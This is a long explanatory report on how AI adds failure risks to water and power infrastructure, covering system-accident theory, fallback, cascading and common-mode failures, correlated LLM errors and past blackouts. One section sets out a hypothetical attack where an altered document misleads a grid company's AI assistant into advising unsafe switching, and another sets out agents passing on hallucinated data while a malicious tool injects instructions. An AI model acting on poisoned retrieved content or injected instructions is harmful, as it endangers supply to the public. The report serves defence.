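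The CIRCIA rule will probably miss most of the failures described here. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* explains that an incident counts only if something jeopardises information or a system "without lawful authority". A demand model trained on data from mild summers could leave a town short of water without any unlawful act or intrusion, so the utility would apparently have nothing to report. CSET found the same gap in 2024. Companies have established channels for sharing information about cyberattacks, but it is unclear what counts as an AI incident and where to report one. The EU's AI Act will be broader, because its reporting duty for high-risk systems includes malfunctions that seriously and irreversibly disrupt critical infrastructure.

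Small operators can't afford all of this. Suppose a proper acceptance test costs €60,000 in engineers' time and equipment. That is 30 cents per customer for the utility with 200,000 customers but €20 per customer for one with 3,000, and the operator has to pay again at the next big update. A small buyer also has little power to change a large supplier's standard contract. Clinton warns that requirements designed for big companies could drive small providers out of the market, and that there are too few competent independent assessors to do the checks for them.

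Small utilities can share the work. If 20 of them use the same controller, they can split the cost of one thorough test, at €3,000 each, and demand the same contract terms as a group. CSET recommends this kind of mutual assistance, including informal arrangements in which operators vet products for each other. Each utility still needs a local check, because one of the 20 may be the only one with sandy water, but the shared test makes that check much shorter.

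A utility that can't do even this should store its models' original outputs, ask suppliers in writing whether a product contains AI, and buy the conventional controller if the answer is unclear. The conventional controller saves less money, but the utility's engineers can work out its behaviour for themselves.

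## How complexity within one facility combines the risks

An engineer who can work out how each controller behaves may still not foresee how the controllers behave together. The sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory of accidents on this problem after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes his conclusion that "the system caused the accident, not the operators" in the control room.

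### Perrow's theory of system accidents

Perrow thought that accidents are inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines interactive complexity as the potential for parts of a system to affect each other in unplanned ways that staff can't see or can't immediately understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part rapidly affects others. At the imaginary water utility, full storage tanks keep the coupling loose because the pumps can stop for hours before a tap runs dry, but a district without a tank is tightly coupled.

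If a system is complex but loosely coupled, staff have time to work out what is wrong. If it is tightly coupled but simple, engineers can plan an automatic response in advance. When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, small failures can combine unexpectedly and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called the result a system accident.

He doubted that better management could help. Tight coupling requires central authority and strict obedience to procedures, while complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, and no organisation can fully have both. He also distrusted extra safety devices, because they add complexity and encourage people to take risks. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

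Researchers who study high-reliability organisations replied that some organisations do dangerous work with very few accidents. They examined US air traffic control, two aircraft carriers, the management of utility grids and firefighting teams. They credited leaders who prioritise safety as well as performance, a culture that combines central rules with local decisions, learning from near misses, and redundancy. The health care literature cites this research more often than Perrow's theory, according to PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), although both are equally prominent in the study of complex organisations.

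Dulac and colleagues think the reply does not refute the argument, because the organisations with good records had loosened the coupling. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can delay or divert a landing. This objection is persuasive for aircraft but less so for grids, where a sudden change in one region affects the frequency everywhere.

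They also reject Perrow's pessimism. They argue that he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, and that designers can also remove a hazard, simplify a system or decouple its parts. Designers can also limit harm without predicting its cause, just as lifeboats can save passengers whatever sinks the ship. Their case rests mainly on engineering reasoning and selected accidents, but it is the most useful of the three positions for an operator, because an operator can change the design of its plant more easily than it can keep its staff permanently alert.

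### What AI adds to an old plant

CISA warns that adding AI usually makes the whole system more complex and inevitably creates new ways for it to fail. If a plant has ten components and any two of them can affect each other, engineers have 45 pairs to consider. Adding five components, such as a model, its data link and a scheduling program, raises the number to 105.

Old equipment adds to the problem because it often can't supply data in a standard format. Suppose the water utility installs a converter so that its demand model can use readings from an old flow meter. When the radio link to the meter drops, the converter repeats the last reading to keep the other software running. In the model's training data, a constant flow occurred mainly on quiet nights, so the model forecasts low demand and the scheduling program leaves the tanks half empty. The converter, the model and the scheduling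 program have all worked as designed, so testing each one separately would find no fault.

Dulac and colleagues point out that accidents can happen in this way without any component failing. Sharma and Pursiainen, who apply Perrow's theory to AI in infrastructure, expect the most serious weaknesses to come more from designs that did not allow for unexpected events than from outright malfunction.

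AI often tightens coupling because it saves money by using up slack. Suppose shift leaders used to keep at least 4,000 cubic metres in the tanks overnight, which lasts eight hours at the night-time demand of 500 an hour. A scheduling model then cuts the minimum to 1,500 because that is normally enough, and the electricity bill falls. But when the tanks are at their lowest, staff now have three hours to fix a fault instead of eight.

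AI can also loosen the coupling. A model that predicts a pump failure 30 days ahead gives the utility time to order parts, and the scheduling model could just as well fill the tanks before a storm. Whether AI tightens or loosens the coupling depends largely on what the operator sets the model to optimise.

Strict timing creates a further difficulty. Old controllers may lack the computing power to run a model, so the utility might run it in the cloud, which adds delay. Suppose a controller has to slow a pump within 200 milliseconds to prevent a pressure surge, and the cloud model answers in 50 milliseconds 99.9% of the time but takes two seconds otherwise. With one request a minute, it would be late about ten times a week. The average response time would still be well under the limit, but each late answer would be as bad as a wrong one. The controller therefore needs a conventional rule for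 what to do when no answer arrives in time.

### A corrupted document at a grid company

Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical grid company whose AI assistant draws on manuals, incident tickets, notes on the grid's layout, suppliers' advisories and internal procedures. In their example, an attacker alters one of these sources, and an employee accepts the assistant's advice to carry out a dangerous switching action.

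The advice looks plausible because it seems to follow procedure. The grid is under strain, and the employee is hurried, tired of alerts and lacks information. The action may not directly damage any component, but it may change protection settings, which determine when a breaker cuts off a line, or assumptions about which power stations will run. Either change can put more stress on neighbouring systems. Other tools reuse the false information, so staff take longer to contain the problem and recover.

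The table shows where each of the four risks could arise. Thapa and colleagues sort the event under different headings, so the placement of the risks is an interpretation.

| Link in the chain | Risk that could enter | What could stop the chain there |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant retrieves an altered document | Larger attack surface | Comparing the document with an approved original |
| The assistant recommends an unsafe action | Hallucination, even from a correct document; biased training data, if past incidents did not include such a strained grid | Testing the action with a conventional power-flow program |
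| An employee accepts the recommendation | Loss of human control, if nobody has time to understand it | A second person who checks it against live measurements |
| The equipment carries out the action | Loss of human control, if nobody can reverse it in time | A conventional interlock that blocks unsafe switching |
| Other tools reuse the false information | Hallucination, if another LLM adds invented details; loss of human control, as errors spread faster than staff can correct them | Marking the information as unconfirmed until a measurement supports it |

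The same chain of events could occur without an attacker. If the notes were out of date, or the LLM hallucinated a switching step from correct notes, the employee would see the same kind of plausible recommendation. Comparing documents with the originals would not catch a hallucination, but testing the switching action can catch an error whatever its cause. The power-flow program is therefore the safeguard most likely to have prevented the outcome.

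The program would need its own description of the grid, based on live measurements rather than the notes the attacker altered. It could also miss a wrong protection setting, because the error may do no harm until a line fails. Changes to those settings therefore need a separate test.

### Agents that accept one another's errors

The May 2026 guidance by ASD's ACSC and its partners describes another fictional scenario, in which the problem starts without an attacker. A planning agent, a retrieval agent and an execution agent divide a task without strong checks. A small flaw in their coordination makes them replan repeatedly and hand each other vague subtasks. The extra messages and tool requests strain the system until parts of it fail.

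Agents then produce hallucinated output, which the next agents accept as true. In this state, one agent picks a malicious or badly configured outside tool. The tool feeds harmful instructions back into the system, compromises another agent, spreads false information and gains access to sensitive data.

An overload of this kind can build up quickly. If every failed request triggers two new ones and those also fail, a single request becomes 1,024 after ten rounds. At the water utility, a retrieval agent that gets no answer from the overloaded historian might invent a tank level of 3,200 cubic metres. The execution agent would then schedule the pumps based on that level, because it looks the same as a real sensor reading.

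The utility could break this chain by attaching a source and a time to every value, and by having a conventional program reject any tank level not backed by a recent sensor reading. A cap on repeated requests would limit the overload. ASD's ACSC recommends strictly controlling handovers between agents and having agents stop and call a person when a situation is uncertain. But an agent that has hallucinated a tank level may not treat it as uncertain, so the utility should not rely on agents to stop themselves. ASD's ACSC also suggests using a second agent to check new tasks against the organisation's policy, but two agents that use the same LLM may make the same mistake.

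### When a model's decisions shape its data

A model's errors can also affect the data later used to refine it. CISA advises operators to keep refining their models with new operating data, which is a sensible defence against drift. But once staff act on a model's output, the new data partly reflect that output.

Suppose the utility's predictive model flags 40 pumps with rising vibration, 30 of which would have failed within a month. Crews replace the bearings in all 40, and none of the pumps fails. The records now contain 40 cases of rising vibration without a failure. A new version of the model, trained on these records, may learn that rising vibration is harmless and stop flagging it. Pumps then start to fail again, and a later version relearns the warning sign from the breakdowns.

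Inspections can create a different feedback loop. The utility might have 100 type A pumps and 100 type B pumps, with worn bearings in 20 of each. If the model wrongly rates type A as riskier, crews might inspect 30 type A pumps and 10 type B pumps. At the true rate of one in five, they would record worn bearings in six type A pumps and two type B pumps. A model that treats uninspected pumps as healthy would then rate type A as three times as likely to have worn bearings. The next year's inspections would follow the same pattern, and their results would seem to confirm the original mistake.

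These examples are calculations, not recorded cases, but the remedies are simple enough to adopt anyway. Crews should record every repair and the condition of the part they removed. Whoever prepares the training data should then use that condition as the label and mark uninspected pumps as unknown, not healthy. The utility could also choose 10 of its 40 yearly inspections at random. It might find fewer worn bearings that year, and ten pumps would give only a rough estimate, but over several years the random inspections would show that type B had been neglected.

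### Why layers of protection must be independent

Operators often respond to an unreliable component by adding a second check. The benefit depends on which errors the second check misses:

chance that both miss an error = chance that the first misses it × chance that the second misses it, given that the first did

If two checks each miss 1 error in 100 and are independent, together they miss 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If the second misses half of what the first missed, together they miss 0.01 × 0.5, or 50 in 10,000.

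Testing each check separately would not reveal this difference, because each could still catch 99% of errors. To measure the overlap, the utility would have to run the second check on the errors the first one missed, and collecting 100 of those would take about 10,000 test errors.

Few utilities can run such a test, but they can look for causes of error that both checks share. LLMs from two suppliers may use the same altered manual. An employee who compares the model's forecast with the pressure shown on the screen relies on the same sensor as the model. Reading a mechanical gauge on the pipe avoids that dependence.

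Checks can also stop being independent when people rely on them. Suppose a shift leader working alone misses 1% of bad settings. The utility adds software that catches 90% of them, and the shift leader, who now relies on it, misses 20% of those the software fails to catch. Together they miss 2% of bad settings (0.1 × 0.2), twice as many as the shift leader missed alone. Perrow's warning about redundancy and risk-taking applies here. The utility could avoid the problem by having the shift leader decide before seeing the software's result.

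### Separate safety systems and hard limits

The clearest way to add an independent layer is a safety system that works without the AI. Sharma and Pursiainen point to ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 international technical report that covers non-AI safety functions for AI-controlled equipment. At the utility, a float switch with its own wiring could stop a pump when the tank it draws from is nearly empty, whatever the AI commands.

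The utility has to pay for the extra sensors and wiring and test them regularly, and the switch will sometimes stop a pump unnecessarily. The switch also protects only against the danger its designers had in mind, so a float switch that keeps the pump from running dry doesn't keep the town supplied.

Dulac and colleagues count protection systems among the least effective and most costly ways to design for safety, and prefer to remove the hazard. The utility could install a chlorine pump so small that, at normal water flow, neither a hallucination nor an intruder could cause an overdose even by running it at full speed. However, the pump might not deliver enough chlorine when the river is unusually dirty.

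Hard limits restrict the commands the AI can give. A conventional program between the AI and the equipment might accept only pump speeds between 40% and 90%, and changes of at most five percentage points in ten minutes. ASD's ACSC recommends constraints that agents cannot override. Sharma and Pursiainen explain that the EU's AI Act includes similar constraints, where relevant, among the oversight measures for high-risk systems.

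Such limits are easy to program, but they don't block a wrong command within the permitted range, such as the hallucinated valve setting of 65% in the old town. Two permitted commands can also do harm together, for example by closing both valves that feed a district. Engineers therefore need limits on both individual commands and the condition of the plant, such as a minimum pressure in every district.

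Most of the cost of these limits comes later, because engineers have to revise them whenever the plant changes, and tight limits give up part of the savings from the AI. A limit could also block the right response in an emergency, such as an unusually high chlorine dose after contamination, so authorised staff need an override that the AI cannot use.

### Fallback and the need to practise it

A fallback lets the utility keep supplying water when it switches off the AI. CISA asks operators to ensure that every process that uses AI can return to conventional automation or manual control, and to include the steps for bypassing or replacing the AI in their emergency procedures. The utility therefore has to maintain its old controllers, stock spare parts and employ enough people to run the plant without the model. Four fallback exercises a year, each taking six people half a day, would use another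 12 person-days. The utility also loses the AI's savings whenever the fallback is running.

A fallback that staff haven't practised may fail because several things have to work at once. Suppose it needs correct instructions, a trained person on shift, working manual valves, a conventional controller with the right settings and a radio link to the crews. If each is available 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five are available together 77% of the time (0.95⁵). If regular exercises raise each figure to 99%, all five are available together 95% of the time.

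Exercises also uncover faults that a review of the documents would miss. The instructions may name a valve that crews replaced two years ago. The old controller may have been designed for tanks that always hold at least 4,000 cubic metres, although the scheduling model has since reduced the minimum to 1,500. If the controller took over at that level, it would have three hours of water left.

Staff will also have to take over under difficult conditions. Sharma and Pursiainen note that stress and too much information impair people's judgement in the same crises that exceed an AI system's assumptions, and they call for substantial investment in simulation-based training and exercises. Most of the US water utilities that attackers hit in July 2026 kept operating manually, so manual fallback can work. But those attacks typically targeted conventional controllers, so they are weak evidence of how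 staff would cope after years of letting a model run the pumps.

Exercises also let the utility measure much of the time it needs to contain a failure, which Thapa and colleagues propose as a standard for judging protection. If staff take four hours to regain control and the tanks hold three hours of water, the fallback will fail even if everyone does their job correctly. The utility would have to respond faster or raise the overnight minimum to well above 2,000 cubic metres, which would lose some of the model's savings.

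## How failures spread between connected infrastructures

A water utility with a well-practised fallback can still fail because of problems elsewhere. Its pumps need electricity, its crews need phones and roads, and its AI may need a cloud service that the grid company also uses. Problems can reach many operators in two ways. In a cascade, one system's failure causes failures in the systems that depend on it. In a common-mode failure, several systems fail from a shared cause, without necessarily affecting each other. Cutting a connection can stop a cascade, but it doesn't protect 20 utilities that have all installed the same flawed model.

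### Four kinds of interdependence

Two infrastructures are interdependent if each relies on the other. In *Identifying, Understanding, and Analyzing Critical Infrastructure Interdependencies* (2001), Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly distinguished physical, cyber, geographic and logical interdependence. They wrote after the 1998 failure of the Galaxy 4 communications satellite and a long power crisis in California had each disrupted other infrastructures.

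Physical interdependence means that one infrastructure needs a material product of the other. Power stations need cooling water, and waterworks need electricity. Suppose the grid company's AI model underestimates demand on a hot afternoon, and the company has to cut off some districts. If the water utility's main pumping station is in one of them, the forecasting error stops the water supply, even though the utility's own AI is working correctly. If the power station then runs short of cooling water, the grid is affected again.

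Cyber interdependence means that one infrastructure depends on information from another. A water utility's scheduling model, for example, might plan each night's pumping around the grid company's price forecast. If the forecast is wrong, the pumps run at the wrong hours, and the utility's own sensors will not show the cause.

Infrastructures are geographically interdependent if a single local event can affect them all. For example, a data centre that runs the utility's AI may be on the same flood plain as the town's telephone exchange. A flood could then disable both the AI and the phones that staff need to run the pumps without it.

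Logical interdependence covers every other link, such as a market, a law or a human decision. Suppose 200 utilities use AI agents to buy cheap electricity, and each agent controls three megawatts of pumps. If the price drops at 2 a.m. and all the agents respond within a minute, demand on the grid jumps by 600 megawatts. Each decision is sensible by itself, and the jump happens even if the agents come from different suppliers and exchange no messages.

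The Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016) observed that most analyses focus on physical and cyber links and overlook logical ones. AI probably makes this gap more serious, because agents can respond to the same price or rule faster and more uniformly than people.

### How a cascade grows

Suppose each failure causes R further failures on average. One initial failure then causes R others, those cause R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total is

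1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

This gives two failures at R = 0.5 and ten at R = 0.9. If R reaches 1, the sum has no limit, and in practice the cascade stops only when nothing is left that can fail.

Small changes in R matter most when R is already high. Suppose every facility has ten others that depend on it, and its failure has an 8% chance of causing each of them to fail. R is then 0.8, and the expected total is five failures. If every facility starts to share data with one more, at the same 8% risk, R rises to 0.88 and the expected total rises by two-thirds, to 8.3.

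Cascades also vary widely around the average. If the number of further failures follows a Poisson distribution, a common assumption for many small, independent chances, about 41% of initial failures cause no others even at R = 0.9. A few incidents that don't spread are therefore poor evidence that R is low.

*Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation* (Ren and Dobson, 2008) applied this kind of model to nine years of outages on a power system with about 200 lines. A longer record shows where a constant R is inaccurate. *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2015) examined 10,942 automatic outages that a North American utility recorded over 14 years. It treated outages separated by an hour or more as belonging to different cascades, and a shorter gap of more than a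 minute as starting a new step within the same cascade.

Of the 6,687 cascades, 84% ended after one step and 16% continued. Based on the counts, those that continued had, on average, a 55% chance of continuing again after each later step. A likely reason for the increase is that every lost line leaves the grid with less spare capacity.

In *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric* (Dobson, 2018), the share of cascades with k steps in the same data is roughly proportional to 1/k³. Under this rule, about 0.5% of all cascades had ten or more steps, compared with 3.7% of those during storms. A model with one constant R, fitted to ordinary days, would underestimate the long cascades that cause blackouts. The data also cover only the lines of one grid, so they can't provide a value of R for failures that spread from a grid to a waterworks.

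### Abrupt collapse in theory and in real grids

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) sets out the best-known theory of how failures spread between infrastructures. It models a power network and a communication network. Each power station depends on one computer for control, and each computer depends on one power station for electricity. The links within each network are random.

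The calculation starts by removing some power stations at random. Any station cut off from the largest connected group stops working, and so does its partner computer. The loss of those computers cuts off others, whose partner power stations then fail too. This goes back and forth until no more nodes (stations or computers) fail.

A single random network whose nodes have k links on average keeps a large working group as long as more than 1/k of its nodes remain. Two interdependent networks need more than about 2.46/k of their nodes to remain. With four links per node, a single network can lose up to 75% of its nodes before it falls apart completely, while the pair collapses after losing about 39%.

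The collapse is also sudden. About 31% of all nodes in the interdependent pair still work just above the threshold, and practically none work just below it, whereas a single network's largest group shrinks gradually to nothing. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of this field, describes the same contrast. If real infrastructure collapsed this suddenly, staff would get little warning, because the last small failure would look like all the earlier ones.

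Buldyrev and colleagues also found that a few very well-connected nodes make a single network robust against random failures but make a pair of interdependent networks more fragile. A major control centre may depend on a minor substation with only two lines, so the centre's many connections don't protect it if that substation fails.

Real grids differ from this model. Failures can spread beyond neighbouring lines, because when a line fails, its power immediately takes other routes and may overload a line far away. In the 14-year record, the next step in a cascade affected a neighbouring line in only 17% of cases, the same line in 23%, and lines further away in 60%. Half of the steps covered more than 100 miles. Parts of a real grid can also keep running after they separate from the rest, if they can balance their own supply and demand.

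Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, tested how much these differences matter. They connected a varying share of the 2,383 nodes in a model of the Polish grid to a communication network, then removed 5% of the nodes at random. In a version of the Buldyrev model, every additional connection between the networks made the failures worse. In a simulation with realistic power flows, connections usually helped, because the control centre could use them to find overloaded lines and reduce supply or demand before the lines failed.

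The benefit remained even when a local power cut could disable communication equipment. It disappeared in a version where generators and customers lost power as soon as their communication node failed. Korkali and colleagues call this case unrealistic because engineers design grids to avoid it. But an operator could recreate it by installing a controller that stops a pump whenever it loses contact with its cloud model, instead of switching to a conventional rule.

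When Korkali and colleagues studied the grid alone, it declined more gradually in the realistic simulation than in a simple contagion model, but it was also much more vulnerable. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, had already found only a mild correlation between measures based on a network's shape and simulated blackout sizes. The Buldyrev result is therefore a good reason to look for mutual dependence, though it is a poor basis for predicting how many failures a country can withstand.

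Connections also provide backup. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) models networks in which each node has a limited capacity and passes its load to its neighbours when overloaded. Adding a few links to another network reduced the chance of a large cascade by up to 70%, because the other network could absorb some of the load. With too many links, the risk rose again, because overloads could spread back from the other network and the extra capacity allowed more load to build up in the whole system.

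An operator that chose the best number of links for itself could therefore increase the risk of a very large cascade across both networks. The model is highly simplified, so its 70% figure doesn't apply to any particular grid, but one operator's interest probably does conflict with everybody's.

### Twenty utilities with one flaw

For common-mode failure, the number of connections between operators hardly matters. Suppose 20 utilities each have a 1% chance of an AI failure in a given year. On average, 0.2 utilities fail per year (20 × 0.01), whether or not their failures have the same cause. The chance of a large failure is completely different:

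| | All causes separate | One-tenth of each utility's risk shared | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| At least one utility fails | 18% | 17% | 1% |
| Five or more fail together | About 1 in a million | 0.1% | 1% |
| All 20 fail together | Practically zero | 0.1% | 1% |

A utility can't tell from its own 1% which column it is in. The difference shows at the regional level, because utilities rely on each other in an emergency. If one fails, its 19 neighbours can send crews, spare parts and water tankers, but nobody nearby can help if all 20 fail.

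When utilities share even a small part of their risk, that part accounts for most of the chance of a large failure. If a tenth of each utility's risk comes from a common flaw, five or more utilities are about 700 times as likely to fail together as they would be if their failures all had separate causes.

AI creates many opportunities for such sharing. Utilities may buy the same predictive model, use different products built on the same LLM, or receive updates from the same supplier. Thapa and colleagues warn that a compromise in this supply chain can expose otherwise independent organisations to the same failure, through connections that don't appear on a map of pipes and power lines. A common-mode failure can also start many cascades at once. If 20 utilities fail together and each cascade averages ten failures, including the first, the expected total is 200. The actual total would probably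 be higher, because those who would usually help are already in trouble.

### Different LLMs with the same errors

Buying from different suppliers protects against common-mode failure only if the products fail differently, and there is evidence that LLMs often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. In one data set, 71 LLMs answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In another data set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

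Models from the same company or with the same basic design had more similar errors. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when their companies and designs both differed. In one extreme case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

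An operator should therefore be cautious about using a second LLM as a check. Kim and colleagues had some models grade others, and each grader overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. They also simulated 20 employers that each picked an LLM at random to choose the best quarter of applicants. About 20% of the applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if the employers' choices had been unrelated. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so not all of this overlap is necessarily error, but choosing different LLMs did not make the decisions independent.

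The 60% applies only when both models are wrong, so it isn't the chance that two models fail together. Models may also agree because one wrong option is especially tempting, and people would probably choose it too. The questions tested general knowledge, and developers have since replaced the models. Kim and colleagues cite two other papers from 2025 with similar findings. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and Wenger and Kenett found that LLMs' answers to creative tasks resemble each other much more than people's answers do. If the trend has continued, today's better models make fewer errors but have a larger proportion of them in common.

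### The North American blackout of 2003

The three large failures that follow show how disruption spreads through real infrastructure, whatever starts it. AI is not known to have caused any of them.

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit an area with about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) puts the affected load at 61,800 megawatts and the cost in the United States at $4 billion to $10 billion. Some places had no power for four days.

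Computers at the Ohio electricity company FirstEnergy started to fail at 14:14, and three of its high-voltage lines failed between 15:05 and 15:57. Another important line, Sammis-Star, failed shortly before 16:06. By 16:12, the north-eastern grid had broken into separate islands. Better information might have helped staff during the almost two hours before Sammis-Star failed, but events in the last six minutes or so moved too fast for them to respond.

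One of the failed programs was supposed to alert FirstEnergy's staff to events on the grid. According to IT World Canada, the interim report of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that this failure "may have contributed significantly" to the blackout. NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, objects in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) to explanations such as "the alarm processor failed" and blames the decisions and omissions of people and organisations. The Task Force eventually named four groups of causes: poor understanding of the system, poor awareness of its condition, inadequate tree trimming, and inadequate diagnostic support from the organisations that coordinate the grid.

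AI was not among these causes, and the alarm program was conventional software. But an AI monitoring model that failed silently would leave staff in the same position, believing that the grid was healthy during the only period in which they could save it.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

In July 2024, a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted organisations around the world. Gulf News reports that it grounded flights and affected hospitals, financial companies, news outlets and government offices. The newspaper draws the lesson that many organisations depend on just a few providers. It doesn't mention AI as a cause.

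This was mainly a common-mode failure. A hospital could fail on the same day as an airline without any connection between them, because both had received the same update. Failures at some organisations probably also affected others, just as airport failures affected passengers, but better separation between hospitals and airlines would not have prevented the initial failures.

A supplier that updates an AI model for all its customers at once could cause the same pattern, but the fault might go unnoticed for longer than a computer outage. For example, 20 utilities might run on a faulty demand model for weeks before a hot day exposed the error in all of them.

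### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all grid power. A 49-member expert panel concluded that many interacting factors caused the blackout, according to ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission operators.

The immediate problem was excessive voltage, which makes generators disconnect to protect themselves. Many of these generators had also been keeping the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of the electrical flow that affects voltage without doing useful work. When they disconnected, the voltage rose further and more generators followed. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) gives the times:

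| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation lost in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts lost in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts lost in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of the continental grid |
| 12:33:21 | Alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

The first and last events in the table were 24 seconds apart. In the simple model, R was above 1, since each loss led to a larger one. Automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers when supply falls short, started in both countries but couldn't stop a collapse caused by high voltage.

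One disturbance can affect many sites at once when they share the same unsuitable setting, and this also contributed to the cascade. Many Spanish renewable plants ran with a fixed ratio between useful and reactive power, so they did not respond to the rising voltage. Many generators also had protection settings that broke the rules or didn't suit the grid.

Neither ENTSO-E's summary nor its briefing mentions AI. They suggest that one task had too little automation, since Spanish staff manually switched the shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use, and staff had no time to connect the rest. heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* also lists a lack of automation among the problems. A conventional automatic switch could have connected the reactors, so the finding supports faster control but not necessarily AI.

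The blackout spread to other infrastructures because they need electricity to run. *'Multiple factors' caused 2025 Spain and Portugal blackout, says report*, a news article, describes lost phone and internet connections and halted transport. The lines to France disconnected automatically, which kept the collapse from spreading. The rest of the European grid was undisturbed, apart from a small area of southern France that briefly lost power.

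The same lines later helped end the blackout. FAU (2025), a German university, describes the links with France and Morocco as crucial to restoring power, along with gas and hydroelectric plants. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. The case therefore supports connections that operators can open quickly and close again more than it supports having fewer connections.

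### Gartner's forecast of an AI shutdown

The consultancy Gartner (2026) predicted in February that by 2028 misconfigured AI "will shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country". Its analyst Wam Voster expects the cause to be an honest mistake, such as "a flawed update script, or a misplaced decimal". In Gartner's example, a power grid's predictive model misclassifies normal demand as instability and cuts power to whole regions.

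The announcement gives no probability, past cases or method, and its example is hypothetical. Gartner offers a longer report to its clients, so others can't check whether that report has better evidence. The forecast is best read as the opinion of a company with relevant experience and a commercial interest, since Gartner also sells advice on managing such risks.

A rough calculation shows how strong that opinion is. The G20 has 19 member countries besides the European and African Unions. If each had a 1% chance per year of such a shutdown, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in three years would be about 44%. To be 90% sure, Gartner would have to believe the yearly chance in each country was about 4%. That is an average of one AI-caused national shutdown per country every 25 years, although no such shutdown has been confirmed so far.

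The forecast would also be hard to judge because Gartner doesn't say how large or long a shutdown has to be, or how much AI has to contribute. An investigation could take a long time too, since the panel on the Iberian blackout took almost 11 months to produce its final report.

The mechanism is plausible. A misconfigured model at one local utility would normally cause a local failure, but a model that controls a national grid, or one that many operators share, could do much more damage. Gartner's advice is sound whether or not its forecast comes true. It recommends an override that only authorised staff can use, tests of every change on a realistic simulation, and a way to restore the previous configuration.

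### Measures against spread

Staged updates are the cheapest protection against a shared flaw. The supplier gives a new model to one utility first and waits before sending it to the others. Suppose 1% of updates contain a serious flaw, and the first utility finds 90% of these flaws within a week. If the supplier waits that week, the chance that an update disables all 20 utilities falls from 1% to 0.1%.

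A staged rollout works best for faults that appear immediately, such as a computer that won't start. A model that fails only in severe heat could pass every stage in spring and then fail at all 20 utilities in July. Waiting is also risky if the update closes a security hole that attackers are already using. Suppliers should therefore keep security fixes separate from changes to the model, so that utilities can install the fixes quickly while still introducing the new model slowly.

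Using varied suppliers makes total failures less likely but partial ones more likely. If 20 utilities use the same product and it has a 1% chance of failing, there is a 1% chance that all 20 fail. If ten of them switch to a second product with an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that all 20 fail drops to 0.01%, but the chance that at least ten fail doubles to about 2%. The change is worthwhile if the ten working utilities can help the other ten, but not if leaving half the region without water is already a disaster.

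Utilities that use different products, however, can't share the expense of testing one product thoroughly. For small utilities, a well-tested common product with staged updates is probably better than several poorly tested ones. If they want variety, the results of Kim and colleagues suggest combining different methods, such as an LLM and a conventional calculation, instead of two LLMs.

A dependency map lists what a facility needs and what its suppliers need in turn. It might show that a utility's demand model, maintenance assistant and alarm monitor come from three companies but run in the same data centre. Thapa and colleagues recommend such maps for AI, together with designs that contain a failure where it starts. The map should include the LLM behind each product, the source of its updates, and logical links such as electricity prices.

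A map can't predict a cascade by itself. In the 14-year outage record, most steps skipped the neighbouring lines, so a plan that protected only those lines would have missed most of the steps. Maps also go out of date when a supplier changes its cloud provider. They would be useful to attackers too, which is why Dobson and colleagues changed the names and times in their published example of a cascade. A simple list of dependencies is still worth having, because an operator must know about a dependency before it can ask for staged updates or an alternative.

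Being able to disconnect is the strongest protection against a cascade, as the rest of Europe found in April 2025. When a failure spreads within seconds, the disconnection has to be automatic. The trigger should be a simple measurement such as voltage or frequency, because an AI model that disconnected a region by mistake would cause the failure in Gartner's example. A manual switch may be fast enough for the utility's cloud model if the tanks hold several hours of water.

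Disconnection protects the systems on the healthy side of the break, but the other side loses its backup. Spain and Portugal had no power after the lines disconnected, and heise reports that some power stations designed to start without outside electricity failed to do so. Korkali and colleagues recommend reliable backup power for critical equipment, so that communication survives a power cut and traffic signals keep working on important roads.

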